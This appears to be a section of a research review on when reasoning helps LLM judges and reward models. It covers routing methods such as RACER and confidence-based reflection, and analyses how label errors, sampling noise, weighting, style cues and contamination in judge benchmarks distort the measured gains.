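Wu and colleagues found that on RM-Bench, reasoning corrected 952 of their 8B judge's wrong verdicts and made 331 correct ones wrong, a ratio of almost three to one. Their counts for the other benchmarks are less reliable. For RewardBench, one table lists 671 corrected verdicts, while another implies 436.

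### A router that learns when to reason

Reasoning corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong, so a system that chose the right mode for each pair could be more accurate than constant reasoning and use less compute. Zhang and colleagues built a system to make this choice, called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing). A small neural network takes a numerical representation of the prompt and both answers as input and determines whether the judge should reason.

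To train it, they had each judge evaluate 40,000 pairs in both modes and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it used. Half of the pairs came from the Skywork collection and half from mathematics and code data. In its basic form, the router solves this problem:

maximise E[*r*(*z*, *a*)] subject to E[*c*(*z*, *a*)] ≤ *C*

Here *z* is the prompt with its two answers, and *a* is the chosen mode. The reward *r* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the number of tokens used relative to a standard verdict, and E is an average over the pairs. With a budget of *C* = 3, the judge can use, on average, three times as many tokens as it would without reasoning.

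A router tuned to one mix of requests may fail on another, so RACER trains against a less favourable mix than the one in its data. It gives extra weight to pairs that the current choices get wrong when calculating accuracy, and to expensive pairs when calculating cost. A limit on how far the weights can move keeps this mix fairly close to the one in the data.

In one experiment with Qwen3-4B, reasoning took 3.4 times as many tokens on WildGuardMix, a safety collection, and 4.7 times as many on OffsetBias, which contains pairs designed to reveal judging biases. A router trained on the first could therefore exceed its token budget on the second. A version that allowed for higher token use stayed within budget but was less accurate. Zhang and colleagues turned this safeguard off for the three main benchmarks, so those results reflect only the accuracy side of the trade-off.

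They also tested two 8B judges from outside the Qwen family, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the standard judge and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the reasoning judge. The random router in the table ignores the content of each response pair and uses reasoning at the same average rate as RACER.

| Budget | RACER, accuracy and cost | Random router, accuracy and cost | RACER's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
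| 2.0 | 79.37% at 2.05 | 73.01% at 2.44 | +6.36 |
| 2.5 | 80.41% at 2.45 | 74.99% at 2.88 | +5.42 |
| 3.0 | 80.87% at 2.89 | 76.06% at 3.15 | +4.81 |
| 3.5 | 80.83% at 3.20 | 76.98% at 3.39 | +3.85 |

The standard judge scored 67.32%, and constant reasoning scored 79.93% at a cost of 4.12. RACER scored 80.87% at a cost of 2.89. Even at the lowest budget, RACER kept about 96% of the gain from constant reasoning with half the tokens, although it slightly exceeded that budget. Its lead over constant reasoning is less than a point, so its lower cost is the more important result.

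With the Qwen3 judges and a budget of 4, RACER scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than the best of three existing routers. For two of the three judges, it also used more of the budget than that router did. The token counts exclude the model that converts the text into numbers for routing. That model has 4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the smallest judge, so the token counts overstate the savings with that judge.

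Zhang and colleagues don't compare RACER with a simple rule that turns reasoning on for mathematics and code and off for everything else. That comparison would show how much of RACER's benefit comes from knowing the category and how much from differences between pairs within a category.

Other routers choose between separate models. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a router that uses a reward model that needs less compute, and sends only the pairs it is uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1. This worked better than sending pairs at random. In *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Tie, Luo and colleagues tested routing across 19 models and found that some evaluators were better suited to structured reasoning and others to writing and roleplay.

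### Can the judge decide for itself?

A simpler option is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. Zhang and colleagues showed the Qwen3 models each pair and asked them this as a yes-or-no question. The models chose reasoning for 99.91% of pairs at 1.7B, 99.51% at 4B and 99.88% at 8B, so their accuracy and computation were almost the same as if they had always reasoned.

The question made "yes" an easy choice because it described reasoning as thinking "step-by-step carefully" and didn't mention tokens, a budget or any other reason to decline. This prompt fails, but one that mentioned the extra tokens reasoning uses might work better.

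Work on other tasks suggests that models need training to be selective about when they reason. *Think or Not?* (2025) reached that conclusion for models that handle images and text, after prompting them to skip unnecessary thinking did not work well. *Ada-RS* (2026) found that after one common form of preference training, Qwen3-8B still always reasoned on tasks that involve calling software tools. Training that also rewarded efficiency made the model reason much less often while maintaining accuracy.

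A judge's internal probabilities are more informative than its yes or no. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained Qwen3-14B to give an immediate verdict and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two choices:

confidence = |log(P(A) / P(B))|

If the confidence is below 5, which means odds of less than about 148 to 1, the judge writes a short reflection and can change its verdict. The three versions scored as follows:

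| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| Reflection when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 |
| Reflection every time | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 |

Selective reflection kept 83% of the gain on RewardBench, 76% on RM-Bench and 61% on JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues also used confidence to decide when their 8B judge should reason. On average, the judge performed as well as it did when it always reasoned, with 22.5% fewer tokens. The token savings were 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where its confidence was rarely high.

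Asking a judge to state its uncertainty in words can also help if the question calls for more than yes or no. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave a 95% confidence interval with each score. Using the width of these intervals to decide which of 500 prompts needed better judgments captured 26% of the best possible gain, compared with 5% when using the gap between the scores.

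Low confidence shows that a pair is difficult, but not that reasoning will help. The confidence rule used by Wu and colleagues sent 91% of JudgeBench's Knowledge pairs to reasoning with the 4B model and 97% with the 8B model, even though reasoning lowered both models' accuracy in that category. In principle, RACER has an advantage here because its training data record whether reasoning led to the correct verdict.

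## How much of the pattern comes from the benchmarks themselves

Faults in the benchmarks explain part of the flat results on chat and preference, but very little of the large gains on mathematics. Some splits leave a judge almost no room to improve, and others are too small to show a gain of a few points. Wrong labels, pooled categories and differences in style that give away the right answer also distort the scores.

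### Room for improvement

Gains in points favour splits where the standard judge makes many mistakes. The share of errors removed, already used for JudgeBench, allows for this. For Jayarao and colleagues' RewardBench scores, the shares are:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53% | 4% | 1% | 39% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 25% | 0% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20% | 47% | 22% | 83% |

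Measuring the 4B model's gains as a share of errors instead of in points reduces the gain on Reasoning from 19 times the gain on Chat to about four times. Chat Hard and Reasoning, which had nearly equal gains in points, now differ clearly, and the small difference between Chat and Safety disappears.

The two smaller models made far more mistakes on easy chat, and reasoning removed about half of them. On Safety, the 1.7B standard judge got 28% of verdicts wrong, and reasoning barely reduced that error rate. Limited room for improvement therefore weakens the claim that reasoning does little for chat, but not the claim that it does little for safety.

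The share of errors removed is unstable when there are few errors. For example, the 4B model's 20% on Chat comes from a difference of only seven verdicts.

### Sampling error

Both judges see the same pairs, so the gain depends only on the pairs where one is right and the other wrong. If reasoning corrects *b* verdicts and spoils *c* out of *n*, then

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

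If reasoning corrected 20 wrong verdicts and made 8 correct ones wrong on 90 pairs, the size of JudgeBench's full Math category, the gain would be 12/90, or 13.3 points. The standard error would be √(28 − 1.6)/90, or about 5.7 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so it would run from about 2 to 25 points. Reasoning probably helped in this example, but the benefit could be very small or very large.

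The overlap counts that Jayarao and colleagues published for the 4B model allow the same calculation on RewardBench:

| Split | Pairs | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | +0.8 | 1.1 | −1.4 to +3.0 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | +18.6 | 2.2 | +14.2 to +23.0 |
| Safety | 740 | +3.5 | 1.1 | +1.3 to +5.6 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | +14.9 | 1.1 | +12.8 to +16.9 |

These intervals are slightly too wide because the calculation ignores the extra information from judging each pair in both orders. But they include only the uncertainty from which pairs are in the test, and a different prompt or another run of the same judge could change the scores further.

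The gain on Chat can't be distinguished from zero. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 1,800 pairs, five times as many as the split has. But the interval rules out a gain much above three points. The gains on Chat Hard and Reasoning are far too large to be due to chance.

RM-Bench's Chat split is less informative. It has 129 prompts with nine comparisons each, and a judge that gets one comparison right tends to get the others on the same prompt right too. If two judges differ in correctness on 10% of comparisons, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 2.8 points when each prompt counts as one observation, and 0.9 points when all 1,161 comparisons are treated as independent. A one-point change therefore can't be distinguished from noise, and neither can most of the changes of one to four points that earlier comparisons found on this split. Small losses at several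 model sizes add less evidence than they seem to, because every model was tested on the same 129 prompts.

Small splits also weaken some claims of large gains. In *RLBFF*, the reasoning model beat its scalar counterpart by 9.5 points on JudgeBench's Coding category, a difference of four pairs out of 42. If, for example, the reasoning model was right on seven pairs that the scalar model got wrong, and wrong on three that the scalar model got right, the standard error of that difference would be 7.4 points.

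### Wrong labels

If a benchmark marks the worse answer as preferred, a judge loses credit for getting the pair right. Suppose a share *e* of labels is wrong, regardless of how difficult the pairs are. A perfect judge then scores only 1 − *e*, and every improvement on a mislabelled pair counts as a loss:

measured gain = (1 − *e*) × true gain − *e* × true gain = (1 − 2*e*) × true gain

With 10% of labels wrong, a true gain of 10 points shows up as 8.

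Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. They collected answers from 114 models and, for each item, fitted a curve for the probability that a model agrees with the label:

P(agree) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply agreement changes with ability. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so *c* is the rate of agreement among very weak models and *d* is the rate among very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. They flagged the item if the *d* = 0 curve fitted better, which means stronger models agreed with the label less often.

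GPT-5.4 then reviewed the labels, using the judgments of several strong models. It found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of the others. The table gives flagged items as a share of all items tested. Land and Bikel's percentages are somewhat higher because they exclude items on which all the models agreed.

| Benchmark | Share of items flagged |
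|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat 9%, Chat Hard 9%, Safety 3%, Reasoning 0.3% |
| RM-Bench | Chat 18%, Code 11%, Safety 4%, Math 2% |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge 14%, Math 7%, Reasoning 5%, Coding 3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise Instruction Following 21%, Focus 10%, Factuality 10%, Math 9%, Safety 7% |

Several splits with small gains have many doubtful labels, including both benchmarks' Chat splits and JudgeBench's Knowledge split. But the match is far from perfect. RewardBench's Safety labels are fairly clean, although reasoning adds little there, and Qwen3-8B gained 17 points on Precise Instruction Following, which has the most doubtful labels of any split.

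On RewardBench's Chat split, a judge that rejected every label stronger models reject, and agreed with the rest, would score about 91%. Qwen3-4B scored 95% without reasoning, so it must agree with some of the rejected labels, and better judgment could lower its score. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored lower on Chat, at 93%, despite doing much better on the harder splits. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is also consistent with some of the labels being wrong.

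RM-Bench's Chat labels are more debatable. Land and Bikel flagged 112 of the 360 Hard comparisons, arguing that an answer forced to be short can be worse overall than a detailed one with a planted error. But RM-Bench is meant to reward correctness over style, so many of these labels are wrong only if detail should count too. The audit also can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that strong models get wrong, and GPT-5.4 may share those models' mistakes. Even so, newer standard judges miss 22% to 25% of the Chat comparisons, and much of that apparent room for improvement may not exist.

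Label errors still can't explain all of the difference between chat and mathematics. Labels would have to be wrong on 47% of pairs to shrink a true 19-point gain to a measured gain of one point, and labels that unreliable usually reflect human taste.

### Disagreement among raters

*J1*'s 70B judge gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 points on preference. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older human-preference test sets at 60% to 70%, which corresponds to *e* between 0.3 and 0.4. If Chatbot Arena votes are about as noisy, a true 7.2-point gain on preference would appear as only 1.4 to 2.9 points. Noise could therefore hide most of a real improvement, so the flat preference result is weak evidence that reasoning does nothing there.

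The formula may understate the problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference training sets ranges from minor to almost 50%, and describes disagreement as greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. If benchmark labels follow the same pattern, label errors fall mostly on the pairs where a quick verdict is likely to be wrong.

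Agreement between raters can be much higher after the ratings are filtered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reported a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.896 on general requests and 0.897 on code, so raters were no less consistent on matters of taste than on programs. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But the researchers calculated these figures after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. Ordinary votes on a public site aren't filtered this way.

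### Pooling and weighting

Zhang and colleagues combine RewardBench's Chat and Chat Hard into one Chat domain of 814 pairs. Grouping Jayarao and colleagues' results the same way gives nearly equal gains for three models that behave very differently:

| Model | Chat (358 pairs) | Chat Hard (456 pairs) | Pooled (814 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +19.1 | +2.1 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +6.6 | +13.5 | +10.5 |
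| Qwen3 4B | +1.0 | +18.7 | +10.9 |

The pooled column suggests a steady, moderate benefit for chat, but the smallest and largest models show opposite patterns. A pooled score is poor evidence of either a flat result or a large gain, because pooling can obscure both.

Weighting creates a similar problem within a split. The 4B model's gain on Reasoning is 19.0 points under RewardBench's official weighting but 14.9 if every verdict counts equally, probably because the more numerous code pairs gained less. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting math and code separately.

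Overall scores depend even more on how much weight each domain gets. On RM-Bench, starting the 7B RM-R1 judge from a distilled model instead of an instruction-tuned one raised its Math score by 16.9 points but lowered its Chat and Safety scores. The plain average over the four domains rose by about 2 points. If every prompt counted equally, the same verdicts would raise the overall score by more than 4 points, because Math has the most prompts.

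Leaving out a section also affects the overall gain. Lambert and colleagues originally included the older human-preference sets in RewardBench's overall score at half weight. Without those sets, the 4B model gains 10.6 points overall. If reasoning made no difference on them, including them would reduce the gain to 9.4.

### Style cues in the mathematics pairs

A judge can pick the right answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs from its formatting alone. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that every correct solution puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer". They swapped the two formats and retested ten leading reward models, none of which reasoned at length before its verdict. Accuracy fell for nine of them, and the average across all ten fell by about 10 points. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model,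 dropped from 95% to 73%, and the generative Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 97% to 83%.

RewardBench's correct and incorrect math solutions also differ in style. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, people wrote the correct solutions and often skipped steps, while a model wrote the wrong ones. The paper's replacement test, RewardMATH, uses correct solutions rewritten by a model and compares each with nine wrong ones. *AceMath* (2024) suggests that the difference in style may partly explain scores above 95% on RewardBench, and notes that most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

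However, that drop exaggerates the effect of style. If the comparisons were independent, a judge that is right on 87% of pairs would pick the right answer over all nine wrong ones only 29% of the time (0.87⁹). Much of the drop could therefore come from the stricter format.

These cues matter most when a study compares a reasoning judge with a scalar model trained on similar data. They can push the scalar model's mathematics score close to 100% and make reasoning look unnecessary. They probably have less effect on comparisons that switch reasoning on and off. The 4B standard judge's accuracy on the mathematics pairs works out at about 65%, again assuming that the difference in weighting explains its two Reasoning scores. A judge that always chose the boxed answer would have scored 100%, so the 4B judge can't have relied on the box much.

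Reasoning might still have helped the judge detect the box. Jayarao and colleagues did not test swapped formats, so their result alone can't rule this out. RM-Bench gives better evidence because it controls for style, and Qwen3-8B still gained 12.6 points on its Math category. The claim of large gains on mathematics still holds, although RewardBench is a poor benchmark for measuring their size.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4 decided some of Chat Hard's labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. This could have helped some trained judges do well without reasoning, and so made reasoning look less useful in this category.

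Reasoning may also make judges less dependent on length. Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the rejected answers in a sample of RewardBench pairs and measured how often the 4B judge kept its verdict. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unchanged verdicts from 59.5% to 71.9% in the Chat Hard category and from 88.3% to 95.1% in the Reasoning category. This advantage would not show up on a benchmark whose better answers are also the longer ones.

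### Overlap with training data

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions, or even its labels, during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several popular training sets that share prompts with tests, including NuminaMath with MATH and Evol-CodeAlpaca with HumanEval. According to Liu and colleagues, RM-Bench takes its mathematics prompts from MATH and its code prompts from HumanEvalPack, an extension of HumanEval. RewardBench's code pairs also come from HumanEvalPack. The problem is therefore most serious in mathematics and code, the two areas with the largest reported gains.

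*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says contamination is a particular concern with Qwen2.5 models, which sometimes improve even when trained on spurious rewards. The RM-R1 judges are built on Qwen2.5, so part of their improvement on older mathematics problems could come from contamination.

Switching reasoning on and off in one model keeps its training the same, but memorized answers could still distort the measured gain. They could shrink it by helping the standard judge, or inflate it if the judge recalls them only when writing out a solution. This is somewhat less of a concern on JudgeBench, because its Math and Coding questions come from LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which regularly add new questions to limit contamination. OpenAI's o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 26 points on JudgeBench's Coding category, though on only 42 pairs.

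Benchmark prompts can also leak into preference data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 prompts in the first version of its training collection may overlap with RewardBench, and that another collection, Preference 700K, contains many matching prompts. Several judges in the earlier comparisons were trained on Skywork data. If any of them used the uncleaned version, its RewardBench scores could be too high, whether or not it reasons.

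Land and Bikel found a more specific warning sign in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro in every RewardBench 2 domain except Math. It agreed with 78% of flagged preference labels, compared with 38% for similar reward models. A model that judged the answers by their quality should disagree with many of those labels.

According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers removed training examples that shared any run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, then searched prompts and answers for shorter matches and found no real contamination. Such searches can miss paraphrases, and they can't detect whether benchmark scores influenced the developers' choice of data or models. Land and Bikel consider both contamination and over-optimisation plausible, and add that a model may have learned the same rule that produced the labels.

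Doubtful labels could have a large effect on the Focus results. The Skywork model scored 98.4% on Focus, which is about eight errors in 495 prompts. Land and Bikel flagged 42 of the 407 prompts they tested. Even if all eight errors fell on flagged prompts, the model's choices matched at least 34 of the 42 doubtful labels. Its 18-point lead over Gemini on Focus is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning judge is worse at spotting answers to the wrong question.
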